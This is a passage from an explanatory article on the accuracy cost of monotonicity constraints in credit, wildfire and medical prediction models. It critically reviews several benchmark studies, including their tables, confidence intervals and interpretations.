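The same constraints reduce accuracy seven times as much when the model lacks latitude and longitude. Location partly stands in for weather, so a model that has it loses less when the constraints prevent it from using the weather freely. The constraints appear to suit the data poorly, because in the right-hand column they remove 82% of the accuracy that the weather inputs add. This is harder to see from the left-hand column alone, where the model has location. One possible reason for the poor fit is that people choose when to light controlled burns based on the weather, which could make the true relation rise and fall.

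The same thing could happen in lending. If a model includes a credit bureau's score, which already reflects missed payments, a constraint on the number of missed payments will probably reduce accuracy very little, even if it has the wrong sign. A small reported loss of accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also lists the unconstrained inputs.

However, adding an unconstrained input can make the accuracy loss from a constraint look larger, because the new input can make a constrained one more useful. For example, income may be a weak predictor of repayment until the model also has the loan size. Adding loan size could then increase both the ablation gap and the accuracy lost to the constraint. Kriuk's argument about overlap doesn't cover this case, since it compares different ways of dividing a fixed set of inputs into constrained and free ones.

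### Different test data, different prices

Fires that are close together tend to be alike, so a random split makes the test too easy. Kriuk also divided the map into square blocks and tested each model on blocks it hadn't seen in training. All the models in this table used both weather and location, except those without weather.

| Split | Unconstrained | Constrained | Without weather | Ablation gap | Measured price |
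|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8316 | 0.7843 | 0.7028 | 0.1288 | 0.0473 |
| 1° blocks | 0.6534 | 0.6078 | 0.5592 | 0.0942 | 0.0456 |
| 2° blocks | 0.6029 | 0.5850 | 0.5602 | 0.0427 | 0.0179 |
| 5° blocks | 0.5854 | 0.5625 | 0.5670 | 0.0184 | 0.0229 |
| 10° blocks | 0.5218 | 0.5357 | 0.5168 | 0.0050 | −0.0139 |

The constraints seem to reduce accuracy less as the blocks get larger, but mainly because the weather inputs add less and less to the predictions. Two lenders could likewise measure different accuracy losses from the same constraint, without contradicting each other, if one tests its model on randomly chosen borrowers and the other on next year's borrowers.

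The last two rows break the bound. With 5° blocks, the constrained model did slightly worse than the model without weather, and with 10° blocks it did better than the unconstrained one. This can happen because the bound applies to the best possible model of each kind, and these models were trained on limited data.

Kriuk estimates the noise from such reversals. In each of 318 comparisons across the study, the reasoning behind the bound implies that one particular model should do at least as well as the other. The other model did better in 18 of them, by up to 0.0220, so Kriuk treats any smaller loss of accuracy as indistinguishable from noise, including the loss of 0.0179 with 2° blocks. The true noise may well be larger, because every model was trained with only one random seed.

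A developer can check whether a planned experiment is worth running by training two unconstrained models, one with the inputs to be constrained and one without them. The difference in their accuracy is the ablation gap. If this gap is smaller than the noise, as it was with 5° and 10° blocks, the experiment can't measure how much any constraint on those inputs reduces accuracy.

### Frequent violations can be cheap to remove

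How often a model violates a constraint is a poor guide to how much accuracy it loses when the constraint is enforced. With location included, Kriuk's unconstrained model moved against the textbook directions in 48% of the tests in which a small change in the weather noticeably changed its score, so its directions were close to random. Enforcing the textbook directions lowered accuracy by 0.0501 with a random split and by 0.0143, which is within the noise, with 2° blocks. The bladder-cancer models of Abbas and colleagues also violated their constraints often but lost negligible accuracy when the constraints were enforced.

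Suppose, as an extreme case, that time in the job has nothing to do with repayment, but a lender's model subtracts a millionth of a point from the score for each year. Almost every comparison on that input is a violation, yet the deduction is too small to change any decision, so removing it doesn't reduce accuracy.

If the best unconstrained model has no violations anywhere, it already satisfies the constraint, so imposing the constraint does not reduce accuracy. Kriuk therefore goes slightly too far in calling violations and accuracy loss logically independent.

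### Where training can go wrong

More data won't always bring a trained model within the bound, because the training objective can differ from the measure of accuracy. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* studies this for error rates, where training programs usually minimize a smoother substitute for the number of errors. If only the decisions have to be monotone, and the most accurate rule overall isn't monotone, some common substitutes can lead to a monotone rule that isn't the most accurate one, even with unlimited data. The hinge loss avoids this, but only if the program finds its exact minimum or the scores are allowed to be non-monotone.

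A monotone score can have close to the lowest hinge loss the constraint allows and still get every decision wrong. This can happen to the lender whose applicants with poor payment records all repay while those with good records all default. Scores run from −1 to 1, and the lender approves anyone at 0 or above. The hinge loss is 1 minus the score for people who repay and 1 plus the score for people who default. If everyone scores 0, the average loss is 1, the lowest that a monotone score can reach, and half the decisions are wrong. If people with poor records score −0.01 and those with good records 0.01, the average loss is only 1% higher, but the lender approves exactly the people who will default. Every decision is then wrong, twice as many as if the lender had ignored the payment record.

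A model without the constrained inputs satisfies the constraint automatically, so if a constrained model does clearly worse than that model, the developer should suspect a problem in training before attributing the gap to the constraint. The lender could also use the model without those inputs, but it then couldn't tell applicants that the merits those inputs record had counted in their favor.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Kriuk's paper yet. The proof is simple enough to check by hand and applies to lending as much as to wildfires, but the size of the accuracy losses in the wildfire results doesn't carry over to decisions about people. The bound also covers only the population on which the developer measures accuracy. If a lender's model relies on postcodes and income adds little, a constraint on income will barely reduce measured accuracy. When the lender expands to a new region,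 the old postcodes no longer help, and the loss from the same constraint may be quite different.

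## How much accuracy has it cost in experiments?

In a 2025 benchmark on five credit data sets, monotonicity constraints lowered AUC by an average of 0.1% to 2.4%, depending on the data set. Older experiments found anything from a gain in accuracy to a small loss, partly because their methods differed widely.

### Five credit data sets, three libraries

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* compares boosted trees with and without constraints in XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Koklev split each data set once, then trained and tested both models on the same cases with the same inputs. The split was random for four data sets, with 70% of cases used for training. For Lending Club, the models learned from loans issued between 2007 and 2015 and predicted loans from 2017 and 2018, which is closer to how a lender would use them.

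Each model also had its own search for good settings, such as the number and depth of the trees. This makes the comparison fairer, because a constrained model may need different settings. The search tried 625 combinations (256 on Lending Club) and used only the training data. With XGBoost, the constrained model ended up with deeper trees than the unconstrained one on four of the five data sets. On Give Me Some Credit, a set of consumer loan records, its trees were nine levels deep instead of three. The constraints already limit overfitting somewhat, which may be why the model could use deeper trees.

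Koklev defines the price as a relative loss:

price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints.

A fall from 0.80 to 0.79 is therefore a relative drop of 1.25%. The table gives the relative drop in percent, with negative values for gains and 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Data set | Test cases | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
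| Lending Club | 225,277 | 0.1 (0.1 to 0.2) | 0.0 (−0.1 to 0.0) | 0.1 (0.1 to 0.2) | 0.1 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.3) | 0.1 (0.0 to 0.3) | 0.2 (0.0 to 0.3) | 0.2 |
| German credit | 300 | 1.1 (−1.0 to 3.2) | 0.2 (−1.3 to 1.8) | −0.5 (−1.9 to 0.8) | 0.3 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 9,000 | 0.8 (0.3 to 1.3) | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.7) | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.6) | 1.1 |
| Polish companies | 3,151 | 2.3 (0.1 to 4.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.6) | 2.0 (0.6 to 3.5) | 2.4 |

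Ten of the 15 losses are statistically detectable, but that is a poor guide to how large they are, because some test sets are much bigger than others. Even a loss of a tenth of a percent is detectable with 225,277 test loans, whereas a loss of 3% could be missed with 300 German applicants.

The intervals are also too narrow. Koklev computed them by drawing 1,000 random samples from the test cases and recalculating both AUCs on each. They therefore reflect how the loss in AUC would vary with different test cases but not with different training cases, because Koklev trained each model on only one training set. Koklev acknowledges the single split as a limitation. On the German and Polish data, a different split could easily change the figures.

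### What AUC hides on the Polish data

Koklev also measured the Brier score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of companies flagged as likely to fail that do fail, and recall is the share of failing companies that the model flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the model flags more companies, and a larger area is better. The next table shows how much worse each measure was with the constraints, averaged across the three libraries. The number of defaults is calculated from each data set's default rate.

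| Data set | Training cases | Defaults among them | Constrained inputs | AUC | Precision-recall area | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | about 166,000 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | about 7,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| German credit | 700 | 210 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | about 4,600 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
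| Polish companies | 7,352 | about 350 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 14.9% | 12.9% |

On the Polish data, AUC falls modestly, precision-recall area falls by 14% to 16% depending on the library, and the Brier score worsens by about 13%. All these losses are statistically detectable.

Such a loss may barely show in AUC because bankruptcies are rare. Suppose 150 of 3,150 companies will fail, and a model ranks 100 of those 150 as the riskiest. A second model is identical except that it moves the next 30 companies, all healthy, to the top of the list. This puts 3,000 (30 × 100) of the 450,000 pairs of one failing and one healthy company in the wrong order, so AUC falls by less than 0.01. But a bank that can investigate only the 100 companies ranked riskiest would catch 70 of the failing companies instead of 100.

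The Brier score is harder to interpret because Koklev reports only the relative change, a 13% increase. Predicting a 4.7% risk for every company would score about 0.045. If the unconstrained model scored 0.030, the increase would bring it to 0.034, and the constraints would have removed about a quarter of the model's advantage over that constant forecast. Koklev describes the increase as worse calibration, meaning the predicted probabilities match the observed rates less well. But the Brier score also worsens when a model gets worse at telling failing companies from healthy ones. Recalibrating both models and comparing them again would show which problem is larger.

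The measures don't always move together. On Lending Club, constraints slightly worsened CatBoost's AUC and slightly improved its Brier score.

### From AUC to applicants

The average loss on the Taiwanese data, 1.1%, is easier to judge as a number of people. Suppose 10,000 people apply for credit, 2,200 of them would default (roughly the rate in those data), and the lender approves the 7,000 with the lowest predicted risk. Koklev doesn't give the original AUC, but Chen and Ye report 0.789 for an unconstrained neural network on the same data. A 1.1% loss would lower that to 0.780.

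Converting AUC into errors requires an assumption about the scores. Suppose the risk scores of people who repay follow a bell curve, and those of people who default follow a curve of the same width, shifted upwards by *d* standard deviations. Then

AUC = Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The lower AUC means that *d* falls from 1.14 to 1.09.

| | Without constraints | With constraints |
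|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.789 | 0.780 |
| Approved applicants who default | 822 | 848 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 1,622 | 1,648 |

The lender wrongly accepts 26 more people and wrongly refuses 26 more. The two numbers are equal because the lender makes the same number of loans either way. If it approved 9,000 applicants instead, it would make about 16 more errors of each kind. With 7,000 approvals and a loss of 0.1%, as on Lending Club, it would make only about two more of each.

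These figures are net of changes that cancel out, so more than 52 people may get a different decision. The calculation also assumes that the model gets worse evenly across the ranking, which the Polish results show can be wrong.

Expressing the loss as a share of AUC also understates it, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The fall from 0.789 to 0.780 is about 3% of the model's improvement over guessing.

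### House prices, 2000

Feelders reported a small loss in accuracy in an experiment with decision trees that predicted whether the asking prices of 119 Dutch houses were above or below the median. He split the houses at random 100 times, with 60 for training and 59 for testing, and grew one tree each time. Of the 100 trees, 61 turned out to be monotone. These had an average error of 14.9% and an average of 3.13 leaves, compared with 13.3% and 7.92 leaves for the other 39.

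The difference in error was less than one house per test set. It was not statistically significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.0615), and this *p*-value is unreliable because the 100 splits reuse the same houses.

More seriously, the experiment didn't impose a constraint. Feelders sorted finished trees into two groups, so the monotone and non-monotone trees came from different splits of the data. He also used the test houses to choose how far to prune each tree, which makes both error rates too low. It probably lowers the non-monotone group's rate more, because a large tree was chosen only when it happened to do well on the test houses, and large trees are more likely to be non-monotone.

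Altendorf and colleagues later cited this paper as an example of poorer classification under monotonicity constraints. It is weak evidence for that, because Feelders called the study preliminary and his later work with Pardoel found that pruning trees until they were monotone slightly improved predictions.

### Very small samples, 2005

Altendorf and colleagues tested their Bayesian networks on between 1 and 50 training cases. Three of their five data sets were medical and two were about cars. They set aside a third of each data set for testing and, for each sample size, drew training cases from the rest 50 times. They compared the same network with and without constraints, and repeated this with numerical inputs divided into two, three and five bands.

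The constrained networks did at least as well as the unconstrained ones at nearly every sample size when the constraints did not force a gap between neighboring rows of the probability tables. For cars' fuel consumption, the constraints made little difference with two bands but helped with more bands and more training cases. Finer bands mean more rows and fewer cases in each, so more rows end up out of order by chance.

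The paper's abstract says that constraints help particularly with fewer than ten training cases, but its discussion is more cautious. The two kinds of network often tied at small sample sizes, probably because most rows of the tables were still empty, which left few estimates for the constraints to correct. Forcing a gap between rows sometimes helped with few cases, but those networks improved more slowly as data were added.

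Results were poor on one data set, which covered survival after breast-cancer surgery. Altendorf and colleagues assumed that survival would fall with age and with the number of affected lymph nodes, and rise with the year of the operation. In the data, the outcome was almost unrelated to any single input, and both younger and older patients had a good chance of survival. Always predicting survival, which was correct for 225 of the 306 patients, beat both networks even when they had 50 training cases. The network's layout was wrong as well as the constraints, so the poor results can't be attributed to the constraints alone.

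### Fifteen data sets, 2009

Ben-David, Sterling and Tran (2009), in *Adding monotonicity to learning algorithms may impair their accuracy*, compared eight classifiers on 15 real-world data sets. Five were designed for ordered classes, such as poor, fair and good. These ordinal classifiers had no meaningful statistical advantage over their non-ordinal counterparts. The ordinal classifiers that guaranteed monotone results had no such advantage even over a majority-based classifier, which presumably always predicts the most common class.

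The main finding is that the monotone methods did no better than always predicting the most common class, although the title suggests they lost accuracy. This is still a poor result, since a classifier that can't beat that baseline has learned almost nothing useful.

The result may reflect those methods more than monotonicity itself. Some older monotone classifiers are very sensitive to noisy outcomes. For example, if the worst-placed borrower on file happened to repay, Ben-David's Ordinal Learning Model would approve everyone at least as well placed. Boosted trees and isotonic regression average many cases, so one unexpected repayment has much less influence.

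### Law students, card holders and school projects, 2020

Wang and Gupta come closer to a controlled comparison. They trained the same additive model with and without constraints, using 70% of each data set for training, 10% to choose the learning rate and 20% for testing.

| Prediction | Inputs | Constrained inputs | Measure | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 2 | 2 | Accuracy | 94.89% | 94.97% |
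| Credit-card default | 2 | 1 | Accuracy | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| Credit-card default | 24 | 6 | Accuracy | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| "Exciting" school project | 2 | 2 | AUC | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| "Exciting" school project | 28 | 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.746 |

Most of these tests had little chance of finding a loss in accuracy. On the bar exam, even the neural network and the boosted trees came within 0.2 percentage points of the additive models, so the choice of model barely affected accuracy. The school-project model with two inputs was only slightly better than guessing. The ablation bound implies that when the constrained inputs add so little accuracy, constraining them can't reduce it by much.

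The exception is credit-card default with 24 inputs, where accuracy fell by 1.16 points. Wang and Gupta attribute this to the randomness of the sample, because accuracy on the training data hardly changed. But about 78% of the customers didn't default, so predicting "no default" for everyone would be about 78% accurate. The constraints removed more than a quarter of the model's advantage over that baseline.

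Chance in the choice of test customers is also a doubtful explanation. The test set had about 6,000 customers, so the constrained model made about 70 more errors. If two equally good models disagreed about *m* customers, the difference in their errors would have a standard deviation of about √*m*. For 70 to be within two standard deviations, √*m* would have to be at least 35, so the models would have to disagree about more than 1,200 customers, a fifth of the test set. That seems unlikely for two additive models with almost the same training accuracy. An unlucky training run is another possibility, which repeated runs could have checked.

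### Additive neural networks, 2022 and 2023

Chen and Ye's additive neural networks, which have one curve per input, lost almost no accuracy on two credit data sets. Chen and Zhang tested the same design on data about reoffending, law students and survival after lung surgery. This table compares each constrained network with its unconstrained counterpart.

| Data set | Test cases | AUC without | AUC with | Errors without | Errors with |
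|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards | 7,500 | 0.789 | 0.792 | 1,305 | 1,287 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 30,067 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 1,978 | 1,980 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 1,803 | 0.715 | 0.717 | 613 | 602 |
| Law school | 4,673 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 417 | 413 |
| Lung surgery | 117 | 0.648 | 0.662 | 24 | 24 |

The totals don't show changes in who bears the errors. On the Taiwanese data, the constrained network wrongly flagged four fewer customers who paid and caught 14 more who defaulted. On COMPAS, it wrongly flagged 24 fewer people who didn't reoffend but missed 13 more who did, a change that a defendant and a parole board might judge differently.

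The largest gain in AUC, on the lung surgery data, means very little. Only 16 of the 117 test patients died within a year. Both networks missed all 16 deaths and wrongly predicted that eight survivors would die, so predicting survival for everyone would have made fewer errors.

Each of these results comes from a single random split of the data and has no confidence interval. The networks were very small, with two hidden units for each input's curve. Even the ordinary network that Chen and Ye used for comparison, in which inputs can interact, had only two hidden units. A larger network or a set of boosted trees might find more complicated patterns and lose more accuracy when constraints rule them out. Cole and Williamson's results are too coarse to show whether this happens.

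### Monotonic Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, 2026

The largest gain comes from artificial data. Krasnov and colleagues generated random formulas that rise with every input, then trained Kolmogorov–Arnold networks with and without monotonicity to reproduce them. The table gives the median squared error over 21 splits.

| Inputs | Without monotonicity | With monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
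| 4 | 105.12 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 16,063 | 0.05 |

Krasnov and colleagues attribute the huge errors to overfitting. But the formulas only produce values between 0 and 1, so always predicting 0.5 would give a squared error of at most 0.25. An error of 16,063 suggests that the network produces absurd values for some new cases, not just that it has fitted some noise. Limiting its output to between 0 and 1 would remove most of that error without a monotonicity constraint. The constraint is also guaranteed to be correct, because the formulas are monotone by design.

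Krasnov and colleagues compare their network with other monotone designs on COMPAS and loan default. Those results show which design predicts best, but not how much the monotonicity constraint reduces accuracy.

None of these experiments used hiring data. The law-school models come closest to admissions, but they predict exam results for students already admitted. An employer therefore can't assume that the loss of accuracy in hiring would be as small as it was on credit data.

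### Three answers from the same customers

Three of the studies used the Taiwanese credit-card data and got different results. Koklev found that AUC fell by about 1.1%, Wang and Gupta found that accuracy fell by 1.16 points, and Chen and Ye found that both measures rose slightly. Sample size can't explain the difference, because all three had about 21,000 or more training cases.

Chen and Ye constrained only the six monthly repayment records, while Koklev also constrained credit limit, education and marital status. The education codes run from 1 for graduate school to 3 for high school, but Chen and Ye list 0, 4, 5 and 6 all as "others". Koklev's constraint therefore requires the model to rate people coded 0 as no riskier than those with a graduate education, and people coded 4, 5 or 6 as at least as risky as those who finished only high school.

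But education and marital status probably don't account for much of the loss. When Chen and Ye removed both, along with age and gender, their ordinary network's AUC didn't fall. By the ablation bound, constraining inputs that add nothing should barely reduce accuracy. The constraint on the credit limit is a more likely cause, because the direction Koklev chose for it is doubtful.

The loss of accuracy may also depend on the kind of model. Boosted trees can treat each repayment code separately and combine it with other inputs, so they could use differences among the three lowest codes, whose correct order is unclear. A smooth model with two hidden units is less able to do this, so it loses less accuracy when the constraint applies.

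Koklev could separate these explanations by training the boosted trees with constraints on only the six repayment records, then adding a constraint on the credit limit. Neither explanation accounts for Wang and Gupta's result, because they used an additive model and constrained the same six records as Chen and Ye. Their accuracy loss may come from that training run.

### Why small samples sometimes gain and sometimes lose

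A constraint can improve predictions by removing noise, but it can also worsen them by ruling out real patterns. Small samples are noisier, so a correct constraint should help most there, but the benefit depends on how noisy the unconstrained model is. Altendorf and colleagues estimated each row of a table from a handful of cases, so there was plenty of noise to remove. Koklev's search had already chosen settings that limit overfitting, which left less for the constraints to remove. In the bladder-cancer study, constraints made no clear difference to AUC, even though there were only 435 patients.

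Constraints caused no detectable loss of accuracy on the German credit data, which were split into only 700 training cases and 300 test cases. However, reversing all four constraints caused no detectable loss either, so the test is too weak to tell good constraints from bad ones or to show that constraints don't reduce accuracy on small data sets. Confidence intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the number of test cases, so detecting a loss of 0.3% with XGBoost would take around 15,000 test applicants.

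Koklev suggests that the loss of accuracy depends on the number of constrained inputs relative to the sample size, because the Polish data have many constraints and a moderate number of companies. But the German data have almost the same ratio. They have 4 constraints for 700 training cases and the Polish data have 41 for 7,352, which are both about 0.6 per hundred cases. The average loss is 0.3% on the German data and 2.4% on the Polish data. This comparison doesn't support Koklev's explanation, though the German estimate is too uncertain to rule it out.

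The share of constrained inputs doesn't explain the losses by itself either. Koklev constrained 60% of the inputs on Give Me Some Credit, nearly the same share as on the Polish data, and lost only 0.2%.

A better explanation for the Polish loss may be that many of the inputs overlap. Koklev requires predicted risk not to rise with net profit or with profit before interest and tax, each divided by total assets. If two companies have the same net profit and one has a higher profit before interest and tax, that company must be paying more in interest or tax. Heavy interest payments can signal dangerous debt, but the second constraint stops the model from treating the higher profit before interest and tax as a warning. With 41 constraints on closely related ratios, constraints that sound reasonable alone could conflict in this way in many places. Removing near-duplicate ratios before training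 would show how much they contribute to the loss.

Koklev also argues that constraints lower accuracy only slightly on the two largest data sets partly because they reduce overfitting. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because overfitting is usually less of a problem with more data. If a constraint rules out a real pattern, a larger sample makes that pattern easier to learn and the lost accuracy easier to detect. The constraints on Lending Club and Give Me Some Credit probably have little effect on accuracy because they fit the data. They concern income, debt, credit scores and late payments, where the expected directions are usually right.

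Noise in the outcomes also affects accuracy, especially for methods that try to fit every past case. Feelders's house prices had unusually little noise. After he divided them into two classes, only 9 of the 2,217 comparable pairs were in the wrong order. Loan defaults are much less predictable, so a method that works on the houses may do badly on loans even if the constraints are equally true of both.

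Finally, some measures barely change even when a model gets much worse. On Give Me Some Credit, predicting that every test customer would repay makes 2,062 errors, while Chen and Ye's two networks make 1,978 and 1,980. A constraint that left a network predicting repayment for everyone would therefore raise the error rate by only about 0.3 percentage points, although AUC would fall from 0.80 to 0.50.
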